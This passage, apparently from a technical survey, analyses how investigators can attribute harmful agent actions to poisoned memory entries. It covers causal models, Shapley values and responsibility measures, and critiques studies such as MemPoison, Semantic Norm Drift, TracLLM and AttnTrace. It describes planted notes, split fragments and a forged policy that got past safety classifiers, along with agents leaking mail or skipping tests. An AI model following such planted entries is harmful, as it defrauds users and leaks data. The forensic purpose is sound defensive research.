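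The saved preference that let the payment through without a second approval may also score 1, although it was legitimate. A but-for score measures how much the action depended on an entry, so a legitimate entry can score as high as a forged one.

The test fails when the attacker plants the same thing twice. Suppose the forged notice arrives in two documents, and the assistant saves one note in session 1 and another in session 4. The software retrieves both in session 9. If the investigator removes either note, the assistant still pays the new account because of the other one. Both notes therefore score 0, and anyone relying on the scores would clear both. MemAudit, the tool by Tan and colleagues, has this problem when a store contains many poisoned entries.

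Something similar happened in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* without any deliberate duplication. One defence removed the tool for recalling stored facts. Three models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, then searched the document collection again, found the forged memo and followed it in 32.5 to 97.5% of runs. Either the stored rule or its source document was enough to cause the harmful action. An investigator who deleted only the stored rule could see the harm continue and wrongly conclude that the rule had played no part.

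#### Harm that needs several entries

The opposite case involves two entries that look harmless separately. Suppose one entry says that the supplier now collects its payments through an agency, and another gives the agency's account number. With only the first, the assistant has no new account to pay, and with only the second, it has no reason to pay the agency. With both, it pays the attacker. Removing either entry prevents the payment, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 for a single wrong payment. An investigator who stops after finding the first entry may leave the second in the store, where one new matching entry could make it harmful again.

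*MemPoison* tests attacks of this kind. In its example, the attacker mentions over three conversations that the company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that its address is deploy.attacker.com. (The address looks suspicious even by itself, so the benchmark's fragments probably vary in how much they depend on the others.) Without defences, such split attacks changed the answer in 51.73% of cases, averaged over ten models. A check that compared each new entry with the store's existing contents reduced this to 22.54%, and reduced the rate for single-entry attacks from 45.37% to 4.77%. Judging entries one at a time evidently works better when one entry contains the whole attack. But split attacks fail if the software does not retrieve all the pieces, which happened in 38.59% of cases when defences screened the writes.

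Removing entries in pairs helps to tell duplicates from fragments. If Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the changes in the output after removing entry i or j alone, and Δᵢⱼ is the change after removing both, *MemPoison* defines their interaction as

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

For the two fragments this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the duplicate notes it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Two entries whose effects add up would give 0. In the benchmark's split attacks, removing all the fragments lowered the match with the attacker's answer by 0.478 on average, and the average interaction was 0.176. If every fragment had been strictly necessary, the interaction would have been at least as large as the effect of removing them all, so many of these attacks evidently still work to some extent when a fragment is missing.

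Scoring pairs of notes is not enough when three notes are identical. Removing any two leaves the third, which still causes the action, so every single score, pair score and interaction is 0.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea that an effect depends on its cause, but they let the investigator look for the dependence under altered circumstances. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether each of two arsonists drops a match, and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. An event X is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

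1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables so that (a) without X, the outcome fails to occur, and (b) with X, it still occurs. Condition (b) must also hold if the investigator makes only some of those changes, or puts back parts of the process leading from X to the outcome as they really were.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match is a cause of the fire, and dropping a match while sneezing is not.

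In one version of the arson story, either match would burn the forest down, and in another it takes both. When either match is enough, the fire would depend on the first match if the second arsonist had not dropped his. That makes the first match a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second. When the fire needs both matches, it already depends on each of them. The duplicate notes fit the first version and the two fragments fit the second, so all four entries are causes, including the two notes that scored 0 on the but-for test.

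Condition (b) matters when one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The outcome depends on Billy's throw only if we suppose that Suzy never threw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we also hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. Condition (b) fails, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

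This works only if the description includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. If it includes only the two throws and the broken glass, both children count as causes. Halpern and Pearl compare this to evidence in court, where a lawyer might point to the side on which the bullet entered to show that one person's shot was fatal and another's was not.

An investigator can look for records that show which possible cause led to the action. If two attackers each planted a note with a different account number, the bank statement shows which note the agent followed. If both notes contain the same number, the statement can't distinguish them, and the investigator needs another trace, such as the agent's recorded reasoning. If the cause could be either a stored rule or its source document, the log of tool calls may show which one the agent read before acting. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*,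 the log often shows that it read both. In 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, the agent searched the document collection again during one of the intervening harmless sessions. The paper concedes that, for the models that did this, the attack's persistence cannot be attributed to the memory entry alone.

Two investigators can agree on every fact and still disagree about the cause if one treats the approval preference as a variable and the other treats it as background. Halpern and Pearl see this as an advantage, because the investigators can then argue about which description fits the world better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such judgements are partly subjective but denies that this makes causation itself completely subjective.

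The definition has also changed several times. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, considers the successive versions by far the most influential accounts of causation, but works out twelve candidate definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. The choice of definition can change what counts as a cause. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock allowed an investigator to hold other variables only at their actual values. Under that rule, neither duplicate note is a cause by itself, because the other note was also there, and only the two together count as a cause. An incident report could use either wording, provided it mentions both notes.

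#### From the entry back to the write

So far the candidate causes have been memory entries, but an investigator wants to trace the action back to the write. This is easy if the entry is unchanged since the agent first saved it. It is harder if the memory software derived the entry from several others, because a write can help cause the derived entry, and that entry can cause the action, without the write having caused the action.

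Suppose an outsider's e-mail puts the supplier's new phone number into the store, and a forged document puts in the new bank account. In session 5 the software merges both into one overview, and in session 9 the assistant reads the overview and pays the new account. The e-mail caused the overview to read as it does, and the overview caused the payment, but the e-mail did not cause the payment, because the overview would have contained the same account number without it. Halpern and Pearl prove that causation does not always carry through a chain in this way, using the example of a patient who gets a first dose of medicine and for whom a second dose would have been fatal. Any merged summary can produce the same pattern.

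Checking each link separately is therefore not enough. A write caused a harmful action if both happened and, under some supposition about the other entries that satisfies condition 2, the action would not have happened without that write.

### Dividing responsibility between entries

Under this definition, an entry either is a cause or is not. An investigator with thirty retrieved entries may want to rank them, and can do so with either of two measures.

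The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the retrieved entries to an empty context one at a time. At some point the harm appears, and the entry added at that moment gets the credit. The Shapley value of an entry is its average credit over all possible orders. For n entries, this is

φₘ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ h(S with m) − h(S) ],

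where the sum runs over every set S of entries that does not contain m.

Two duplicate notes can be added to the context in two orders, and whichever comes first causes the harm. Each note gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its average value is 1/2. With two fragments, the harm appears only when the second is added, so each fragment also has a value of 1/2. If there is no harm with an empty context, the values always add up to 1, so they are easy to read as shares. But because they are the same in both cases, the operator cannot use them to determine whether deleting one entry would have prevented the loss.

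Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure, the degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause, and otherwise 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. Each duplicate note has a degree of 1/2, because the other note has to be removed before the action depends on it. Each fragment has a degree of 1, because the action already depends on both.

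So the degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases that the Shapley value does not. Its drawback is that the degrees are not shares of a total. If ten fragments are all necessary, each has a degree of 1.

In a third case, all of these scores can badly mislead someone looking for an attacker. Suppose the store contains the two forged notes and the legitimate approval preference, and the wrong payment goes through only if the preference and at least one note are in the context. If the three entries are added one at a time, the preference completes the conditions for the wrong payment in four of the six possible orders, and each note does so in one.

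| Case | But-for score | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two notes, either sufficient | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two fragments, both necessary | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Two notes, either sufficient, plus a necessary preference | Notes 0 each, preference 1 | Notes 1/6 each, preference 2/3 | Notes 1/2 each, preference 1 |

In the last row, the user's own preference scores higher than each forged note on every measure. An attacker who adds more copies widens the gap, because each copy's score shrinks. The remedy is to score entries in groups. If the investigator knows that both notes came from the same sender and removes them together, the pair has a but-for score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as the preference. This requires some knowledge of where the entries came from, so it is hard to establish cause and origin one after the other.

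The Shapley value is also expensive. Ten retrieved entries have 1,024 possible subsets, and the agent may need several runs on each.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which the degree of responsibility predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model. But Halpern (2014) calls the definition naive in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. He suggests variants that weight some causes more than others or count how many different changes would make a cause decisive, and he notes evidence that people also consider this count.

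### When the model might have erred anyway

All of this assumes that the agent always does the same thing when given the same entries. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to harm on one run and not on the next. We must then replace the function h with p(S), the probability of harm when the entries S are in the context. An entry's effect is how much it changes that probability.

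Suppose a coding agent has a planted record that encourages it to skip the tests before a release, and it skips them in 90 of 100 runs with the record and 60 of 100 without it. The record raises the probability of skipping by 30 percentage points. But an investigator explaining a single bad release wants to know how likely the agent would have been to run the tests that time without the record.

The two percentages give a range for the answer. If the record never makes the agent more careful, it accounts for 30 of the 90 bad runs, or one third. If it sometimes does, it could account for up to 40 of them, since only 40 runs without the record go well. The probability is therefore between 33% and 44%. Jin Tian and Pearl had earlier studied this quantity as necessary causation, and Halpern and Pearl distinguish it from actual causation. Here the agent may well have used the planted record, but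 more likely than not it would have skipped the tests anyway.

The invoice example is much clearer because the assistant could hardly have invented the attacker's account number. Most published experiments are like this. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, none of the 2,520 runs without an attack triggered the detector for leaked mail. That is weak evidence about how often agents leak mail through carelessness, because those runs contained no attacker's address and no secret document to leak. In *MemPoison*, the models answered correctly in 94.4% of clean runs, and nearly all the remaining answers were ambiguous or unclear, so the planted answer almost never turned up by chance. Real incidents can involve a wrong amount or a skipped check, which are errors that agents also make without a planted entry. Before attributing such an error to an entry, an investigator has to measure how often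 the agent makes it with the entry removed.

### Cause and blame

Several parties can be fully responsible, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, for one event. The payment in the invoice example would have gone to the right account if the attacker had not forged the notice, if the developer had not let the assistant save bank details from documents, if the model had not followed the note, or if the clerk had not opened the document. Each of the four parties has a degree of responsibility of 1, and adding another party does not reduce anyone's degree.

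A person's degree of blame depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the expected degree of responsibility, calculated from the probabilities the person assigned to the possible situations before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

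By this measure, the clerk, who opened what looked like a routine document, deserves almost no blame, and the attacker, who planned the outcome, deserves a great deal. The developer's blame depends on whether we judge by what the developer believed or by what it should have known. In Halpern's example, a patient dies of a side effect the doctor did not know about, and the doctor's blame is 0 by the first standard and high by the second. Researchers have demonstrated planted memories in a major product since 2024, so a developer can hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. A developer may still have put the risk at only 2% per customer, which makes its degree of blame 0.02 for any one loss. But if it has a thousand customers and the risks are independent, an attack on at least one of them is almost certain.

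The developer's part is also an omission, and almost anyone could be said to have omitted something. Halpern and Pearl imagine a hospital with 100 doctors, where the doctor assigned to a patient forgets to give the medicine and the other 99 don't give it either. Those 99 become causes only if the person describing the case includes their inaction as a variable, and there is usually no reason to. Similarly, the supplier's mail provider could perhaps have stopped the forged notice, but whether that failure belongs in the account depends on whose job it was to stop it.

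A developer might reply that the forger's crime breaks the chain of causation. Halpern notes that legal writers sometimes treat a third party's deliberate malice as an abnormal intervention that changes the assessment of cause, though how courts would apply this to AI agents is a separate matter.

The model contributed too, and another model might have behaved differently. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, GPT-5 sent the mail to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in 10 of 10. Calculating the model's degree of blame would require the probabilities it assigned to each situation before acting, which probably no one could supply. In practice, the question becomes how much blame belongs to the companies that trained the model and chose it for the job. Even for people, Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and available alternatives, so a forger and a reckless administrator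 with the same expectations would have the same degree of blame.

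## Telling a poisoned memory from a faulty or misaligned model

Ranking memory entries by how much they contributed to a harmful action makes sense only if memory contributed at all. The operator may well suspect the model instead. A model can be faulty, meaning that it makes mistakes, or misaligned, meaning that training left it with aims or habits its developers did not want. The usual response is to red-team the model, which means probing it with difficult or hostile prompts, and then retrain it. If a planted entry caused the harm, these steps leave it in memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this mistake the Misattribution Gap and argue that an attacker can exploit it.

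### A planted company policy

Their example is a company where three agents prepare a report for the board. One pulls customer records, another summarises regulations and the third writes the report. The compliance team finds raw customer numbers in the report, which breaches company policy and European data protection law. The company retrains the model and the numbers disappear, but they return one reporting cycle later. Three months before the discovery, somebody had uploaded a document made to look like a compliance policy to the store that all three agents search. The agents treat it as an instruction to include the customer number.

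Ahad and colleagues call this attack Semantic Norm Drift. The attacker needs only permission to upload a document, and the document contains no outside address or command to ignore earlier instructions. The most explicit version of the document cites a regulation and gives three reasons for including the field. The most abstract version describes a procedure that implies the field without naming it.

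The study tested 70 planted documents, 50 about financial reporting and 20 about health records, in a store with 90 ordinary documents. Each agent retrieved the three documents closest to its query. The main measure compared the share of the agents' outputs that contained a forbidden identifier with and without the planted document in the store. The 65 planted documents that had an effect raised this share by an average of 69 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On four smaller models, the average increase was between 51 and 64 points.

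The measured amount of harm depends heavily on the detection method. A text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, whereas a second model acting as judge found it in 87.7%. According to the paper, the figures differ because many outputs contain the identifier without using its name, so the higher figure depends on the judge's accuracy.

The pipeline also writes its outputs back to the store after each session. In a longer test with the 14 strongest documents and four models, the share of outputs without the identifier fell to about 19% of its starting value within five sessions and was still at that level after twenty.

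Four safety classifiers, which are models trained to flag harmful or hostile text, checked each document on upload, when each agent retrieved it, and in the finished report. Neither Granite Guardian nor AprielGuard flagged anything, even though AprielGuard's training covered memory poisoning. The abstract gives zero detections for all four, but in the detailed results LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents on upload, so it is still worth looking for old alerts.

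The researchers attribute the low detection rates to the documents' policy style. When they rewrote five documents as blunt orders to include the field, WildGuard blocked four. But the other two classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, still blocked only one each.

The agent's reasoning contained a much better trace, but gpt-oss-20b writes it to a separate field that the classifiers did not read. For 59 of the 65 documents, the agent cited the planted policy as its authority and then complied. A model's stated reasons are not always its real ones, but an investigator who had kept that field would know which document to examine.

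### What a session log cannot settle

Ahad and colleagues argue that someone who audits only the model cannot tell the two explanations apart. According to their Theorem 1, for any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced the same series. To prove this, they construct the misaligned agent by replacing the planted document with harmless filler that the search ranks equally high, and training the model to include the forbidden identifier as often as the poisoned agent did. The reports and the classifiers' verdicts then look the same in both sets of logs.

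This result shows only that such a model could exist, which is far from showing that one is likely. The model would have to leak exactly the field that the planted document specifies, and start doing so when the document arrived.

The proof also has a gap. The logs in the proof include the documents that each agent retrieved, so one log contains a policy about customer numbers where the other contains filler. The paper's answer is that the policy looks legitimate and the classifiers passed it, so no field in the log sets it apart. A person who reads the two texts will see the difference immediately. What the person may miss is that the policy is a forgery, because companies do have documents like this. For the machine-written documents, the researchers kept only those that three reviewers, unaware of the study's purpose, had rated as plausible company policy. (The reviewers also rated how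 worrying each document was. On the scale as printed, the cut-off would have kept the most worrying ones, which is presumably a misprint.)

The theorem applies to an investigator who can only read logs. One who still has the model can give it the same task with a cleaned memory store, such as a backup from before the upload. The poisoned agent would then stop leaking, while the misaligned agent in the proof would continue because the behavior comes from its weights. Ahad and colleagues include red-teaming among the methods that cannot tell the two apart, but that holds only if the red team leaves the poisoned store connected. Their own measure of harm, which subtracts the harm without the document from the harm with it, makes the comparison needed to distinguish them.

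In five of the 70 cases, that comparison showed that the planted document was not the cause. With only ordinary documents in the store, gpt-oss-20b already put the identifier in its outputs, and adding the planted one made no difference. An investigator who found the forged policy and stopped there would have wrongly blamed it for the model's behavior.

Removing only the suspect material is a more precise test than emptying the store, because an empty store also lacks the company's genuine rules, which may normally keep the model from leaking. If the harm stops when only the suspect material is removed, something in that material was necessary for it, though the model may still deserve criticism for believing what it read. The investigator can also keep the store and change the model. All five models in the experiment leaked more with the planted documents, which would be unlikely if the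 cause were one model's training. This is weaker evidence than the removal test provides, since models from different companies often share weaknesses.

It is unclear how often companies retrain a model and then see the same violation return. Ahad and colleagues claim that field data document 31 organisations in this loop, but elsewhere they describe the same 31 as companies that Microsoft had caught planting material in AI assistants' memories, which makes them the attackers. The paper also reports no experiment in which anyone retrained a model and the violation returned.

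### Three log-reading methods and 64 cases

The evidence that investigators would blame the model comes from tests of Who&When, a set of three methods that another group published in 2025. In each method, a language model reads the log of a failed task and identifies the agent responsible and the step where the error occurred. It reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves it to locate the error. Ahad and colleagues applied all three methods to 64 cases of confirmed harm in which the correct answer was always the planted memory.

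| Method | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" | 0.500 |
| Repeated halving | 64 "model" | 0.000 |
| Step by step | 64 "ambiguous" | 0.000 |

The abstract's statement that "the attribution system confidently blamed the model" in all 64 failures is true only of the halving method. The method that read the whole log was right half the time.

The paper compares these results with 0.535, the accuracy published for Who&When on ordinary failures, and concludes that planted memories are harder to attribute. But 0.500 and 0.535 differ by only about two cases in 64. The published figure is also for a different task, picking the responsible agent out of several, so it isn't a sensible baseline for choosing between memory and model.

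The p-value that the paper repeats throughout, 5.21 × 10⁻²², comes from the same baseline. It is 0.465⁶⁴, the probability that a method that is right 53.5% of the time would be wrong on 64 independent cases in a row. But the cases were not independent in any useful sense, because they were all variants of one attack on one kind of pipeline. If a method gives the same answer every time, the later cases add very little evidence to the first.

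The researchers counted "ambiguous" as an error because they assumed a company that got this answer would retrain its model anyway. But if Theorem 1 is right, "ambiguous" is the only defensible answer from a log alone, and a sensible company might respond by inspecting the memory store.

So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an automated log-analysis tool can be consistently and completely wrong about a planted policy, depending on the method it uses. Operators using such a tool should find out whether it ever checks memory as a possible cause.

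### Counterfactual Composition Testing

The remedy that Ahad and colleagues propose applies the but-for test to the store, one entry at a time:

1. Run the task three times with the store unchanged. If the harm does not appear in at least two runs, stop, because there is nothing stable to explain.
2. Sort the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Take out the first entry and run the task three more times. If the harm persists, put the entry back and try the next one. The first entry whose removal stops the harm in at least two of the three runs is the presumed cause.

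In a store with 91 documents, this could take 276 runs of the whole pipeline. It should usually take far fewer, because a policy that has to reach all three agents will be near the top of the list. Emptying the store first would take only three runs and would show whether it is worth searching for a single entry.

In tests on 25 attacks and 14 harmless scenarios, the procedure found the planted document in 21 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. In one of the other four attacks, the harm did not recur at the first step. Excluding that case gives the reported rate of 21 of 24, or 87.5%. RAGForensics, an earlier tool that judges the content of retrieved passages, found none of the planted documents.

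The contrast with RAGForensics is convincing for this kind of attack, but the figures are imprecise. Finding 21 of 24 is compatible with a true success rate of about 69% to 96%, and zero false alarms in 14 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%. These ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent, and the 25 attacks used only eight planted documents on three models.

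The published result is also the last of six rounds of testing. Between rounds the researchers changed the set-up, for instance by adding repeat runs for one model or replacing a document that gave borderline results, and they stopped once the results met all three of their targets. In the first five rounds the procedure found 76% to 84% of the causes, before any exclusions, and two of those rounds had a false alarm. So the success rate is fairly stable, but the published result of no false alarms partly reflects which round was reported.

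In three of the misses, gpt-oss-20b continued to write patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues call this a property of the model, not a failure of the method, and attribute it to clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the store. The model might have leaked the identifiers anyway, in which case blaming it is correct. Or the agents' earlier outputs, which the pipeline had saved, might have led the model to keep writing them without the original document. Removing one entry at a time cannot separate these explanations, because every other tainted entry stays in the store during each run, but testing with a backup from before the attack could.

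The paper also suggests Retrieval Concentration Monitoring, a way to find suspect documents that takes less computation. A planted policy has to match the different queries of all three agents, while the eight ordinary documents tested each matched at most one query. A score based on this difference perfectly separated those eight from 18 planted documents. I would not expect such a clean separation in a real company, where a genuine data protection rule would also match all the agents' queries. The printed formula for the score averages the distances between the queries. For three queries that average cannot exceed 1.5, yet the financial documents score 1.544, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.

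### A warning sign in the order of tool calls

All of these tests require somebody to run the agent again. In June 2026, Leong's *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* proposed a detector that needs only the ordered list of tools an agent called, without any of the text. Leong has since rewritten and retitled the paper, and the new version, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), retracts the original's main practical advice.

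The attack is the forwarding rule from *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, also by Leong. When the user later asks for an e-mail, the agent can list only the names of its stored facts, so it has to call a recall tool to get the attacker's address. A successful attack should therefore always contain a recall followed by a send, and the simple detector flags any session with that order.

Leong tried it on 2,520 sessions with nine open models. The attack succeeded in 1,919 of them, and the rule flagged 1,879 of those. It also flagged 40 of the 601 sessions where the attack failed. The usual summary of such results is the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no rule, it is the average of the share of positives it catches and the share of negatives it leaves alone:

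(1,879/1,919 + 561/601) / 2 = (0.979 + 0.933) / 2 = 0.956.

A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, raised the AUC to 0.990 using 19 features of the call sequence, such as the number of recalls. Both AUC figures appear in both versions of the paper, but the interpretation and the results on honest sessions changed.

| | Second version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, AUC | 0.956 | 0.956 |
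| Classifier, AUC | 0.990 | 0.990, equalled by a lookup table |
| Honest sessions flagged | 24.7–52.6% | 24.7–57.6% |
| Adding a check on the recipient | Recommended | Withdrawn |

Memorization explains most of the classifier's apparent skill. The 2,520 sessions produce only 22 different combinations of the 19 features, so nearly every test session has the same feature values as a session in the training data. A lookup table that stores the usual outcome for each combination does as well as the random forest. When Leong tested the classifier only on combinations it had never seen, its accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same as always answering "attack".

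A more basic problem with using either AUC in an investigation is that all 2,520 sessions had a poisoned memory. The negatives were attacks that a defence had blocked or the model had refused, so the AUCs measure how well the detector separates successful attacks from failed ones, not how well it separates a poisoned agent from a healthy one.

Even the narrower task gets harder with newer models. In 120 attacked sessions, GPT-5.1 sent the mail to the attacker 75 times, but in 119 sessions it recalled a fact before sending. At least 44 of the 45 failed attacks therefore had the same call order as the successful ones, so the rule could hardly separate them.

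#### Memory reads that leave no call

The detector works only if the agent has to call a tool to read its memory. Under that condition, the evidence for it is good. Leong checked 289 successful attacks across 87 scenarios, covering two kinds of memory search and two ways of sending data out. In every attack, the agent read its memory before it took the harmful action.

The pattern did not hold when the software itself put the attacker's address into the context. GPT-4.1 sent the mail without a prior recall in 14 of 21 successful attacks, and GPT-4o did so in 14 of 19. In another test, the software searched the store and inserted the results. The agent had no memory tool, so none of the 53 successful attacks contained a recall.

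OpenClaw's memory searches would appear in a log of tool calls, but the automatic memory loading in HERMES and ChatGPT would not. For assistants that load memory automatically, an empty list of memory calls therefore doesn't show that no memory was loaded. An operator can fix this by having the software log its own retrievals, and Leong points out that common logging standards already provide a record type for them.

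A log sometimes shows the agent saving a memory even when it doesn't show the agent recalling one. Of the 28 successful attacks above that lacked a recall, 24 included a call that saved a fact before the agent sent the email. The original logs did not contain the saved text, so Leong reran the test with fuller logging. In all 37 successful attacks in the rerun where the agent saved something before sending, it had saved the attacker's instruction. But the agent also saved something before sending in 22 of 33 sessions without an attack, so an investigator would need the saved text as well as the call.

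#### Honest tasks with the same calls

An agent that looks up a project deadline and then emails the team about it makes the same calls in the same order as an agent under attack. Leong ran 4,160 sessions with 13 models and no attacks. The detector flagged 24.7% of the sessions in which looking up a fact was optional and 57.6% of those in which the instructions required it. Across these sessions and 200 more from another model, it flagged all 1,713 in which a recall preceded a send and none of the other 2,647.

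The detector raised more false alarms for models that habitually checked their memory before writing an e-mail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually did, and the detector flagged 76 to 100% of their honest sessions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent the e-mail without looking anything up, and the detector flagged none of their honest sessions. GPT-4.1's result changed when its memory had a search function instead of exact lookup, and it searched before 82.5% of its honest e-mails.

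If one session in a hundred is a real attack, even the lowest of these false alarm rates would give an operator about 25 false alarms for each attack caught.

The second version addressed this by flagging a session only if the mail also went to an outside address. That seemed to work because all the honest mail in the study went to colleagues. Leong then tested honest tasks that involved writing to clients, suppliers and auditors. Agents sent 129 such e-mails, all to outside addresses by design, and the combined check flagged 58 of them (45%). The current version no longer recommends this check.

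False alarms on ordinary traffic matter less after an incident, when the investigator already knows which e-mail was wrong. But the order of the calls still does little to separate the possible explanations. A misaligned model could look up a contact and decide for itself to write to somebody else, leaving the same calls in the log. An instruction in the user's prompt can also produce the same sequence. In a small test of such instructions, 7 of 20 agents recalled a stored fact before sending, although they already had the address. The raw log of that test is missing from the released data, so nobody else can check it. Leong has therefore withdrawn an earlier claim that a recall before a send implies a poisoned memory.

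The absence of a recall is more informative. If the agent can read its memory only through logged calls, and no such call came before the e-mail, the address did not come from memory in that session. The investigator should then check that session's prompt, files and web pages.

When there was a recall, the investigator can read the text it returned, which the detector deliberately does not do. If the attacker's address is in that text and nowhere earlier in the context, it came from the memory store. The same check would work for the account number in the invoice example. It would fail for the board report, because the customer numbers came from the company's own database and the output contains no detail from the attacker. In that case, the investigator has to run the agents again without the policy.

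## Finding the responsible passage in the model's context

When the output contains no detail from the attacker, an operator who kept the context can use context attribution instead of running the agents again. In this method, software estimates how much each passage in the context contributed to the harmful output. It needs the request, the output, the retrieved entries and anything else the model read at that point. A model only rereads the recorded text, so there is no risk of making the payment a second time.

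### Changing the context and measuring the effect

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software can therefore give a model the context and the recorded output, and calculate how likely the model was to produce that output. If removing a passage from the context lowers that probability, the passage probably contributed to the output.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts from three ways of turning these probabilities into scores. The simplest gives the model only one passage and uses the probability of the output as that passage's score. Leave-one-out removes one passage and measures how far the probability drops, which is the but-for test with a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. The third estimates each passage's Shapley value by adding the passages in a sample of random orders and averaging the rise in probability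 when that passage is added.

The single-passage score misses fragments that work only in combination, and leave-one-out misses duplicates. Shapley values handle both cases but take far too long to compute. With 20 random orders, the calculation took more than an hour per output on stories averaging 18,409 words.

Their tool, TracLLM, saves time by scoring groups of passages. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that contributed most:

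1. The software halves the context repeatedly until it has more than five groups. Here it ends up with eight groups of 25 passages.
2. It scores each group as if the group were one passage.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. It halves the five it kept, scores the new groups, and continues until every group is a single passage.

This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, compared with 200 passage scores for a direct calculation.

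TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the rises measured for each fragment. When two fragments work only together, whichever comes first in a random order produces no rise, so about half of each fragment's measurements are close to zero and would pull down an ordinary average. The change should also help with duplicates. Each of two identical notes comes first in about half of the orders, so the largest fifth of its rises are all near 1, and it scores about 1 where the ordinary Shapley value would be 1/2. By the same arithmetic, an attacker would need more than about five copies before the scores began to shrink. The scores are no longer shares of a total, but this doesn't matter to an investigator who only wants to find the entries.

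Finally, TracLLM runs the search three times, once with each scoring method, and gives every passage the highest of its three scores. If the attacker may have planted more passages than the tool reports, the investigator can remove the reported ones and repeat the search until the model's output changes. With ten injected instructions and five passages reported per run, this took 2.11 runs on average and found 80% of the planted passages.

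Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage under two conditions. The tool must report at least as many passages as are responsible, and the output must require either all of them or any one of them. The proof therefore covers pure fragments and pure duplicates, but not the earlier case in which the payment requires a legitimate approval preference and either of two forged notes. If one note falls into the same group as the preference, that group is enough to trigger the payment, and the other note adds nothing to any combination of groups. The search may then discard the second note. Removing the passages found and repeating the search would not recover it, because the payment cannot happen without the preference. The investigator would have to put the preference back first.

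### Reading attention weights

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which a model already computes whenever it reads a text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in successive layers. In each layer, components called attention heads mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. An earlier token's attention weight is its share of that mixture, so the weights a head uses to update one token add up to 1.

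The software gives a model the context followed by the recorded output. It then averages the attention weights over all heads, layers and output tokens, which gives each context token one number for how much the output drew on it. Averaging those numbers within each passage gives a crude score for the passage. In the main tests, the researchers had planted 72 to 87% of the passages that this score picked out.

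Most of the weight in a passage falls on a few tokens, often full stops, which the researchers suspect the model uses to collect information from the sentence. The other tokens add mostly noise to the crude score, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage.

The other difficulty is that similar passages share the attention. The weights add up to 1, so if m tokens suit the output equally well, each can have a weight of at most 1/m. Ten copies of a forged notice could therefore each look unimportant. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove a looser limit for tokens that are similar but not identical. They also replaced ordinary documents with poisoned ones, keeping the context length fixed, and found that the highest weight on any poisoned token fell as the number of poisoned documents grew.

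To counter this, AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages, computes scores for that subset alone, and repeats this 30 times. If the context contains two forged notes, each appears without the other in about 60% of its subsets. A passage's final score is its average over all 30 draws, counting zero for each draw that left it out. As printed, this formula makes the score depend partly on chance, because a passage drawn 9 times scores 40% lower than an equally influential one drawn 15 times. Dividing each passage's total by the number of times it was drawn would avoid that.

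Both teams used the same two main tests. In the first test, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give a certain wrong answer into a long document, which the software split into 100-word passages. In the second, they added five poisoned documents to a collection of millions, and the software retrieved 50 documents to answer a question. Each method selected five passages. Precision is the share of the selected passages that the researchers had planted, and recall is the share of all planted passages that the method selected. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the ranges cover three datasets for each attack.

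| Method | Instructions in a long document: precision | Recall | Seconds | Poisoned documents: precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 | 2 |
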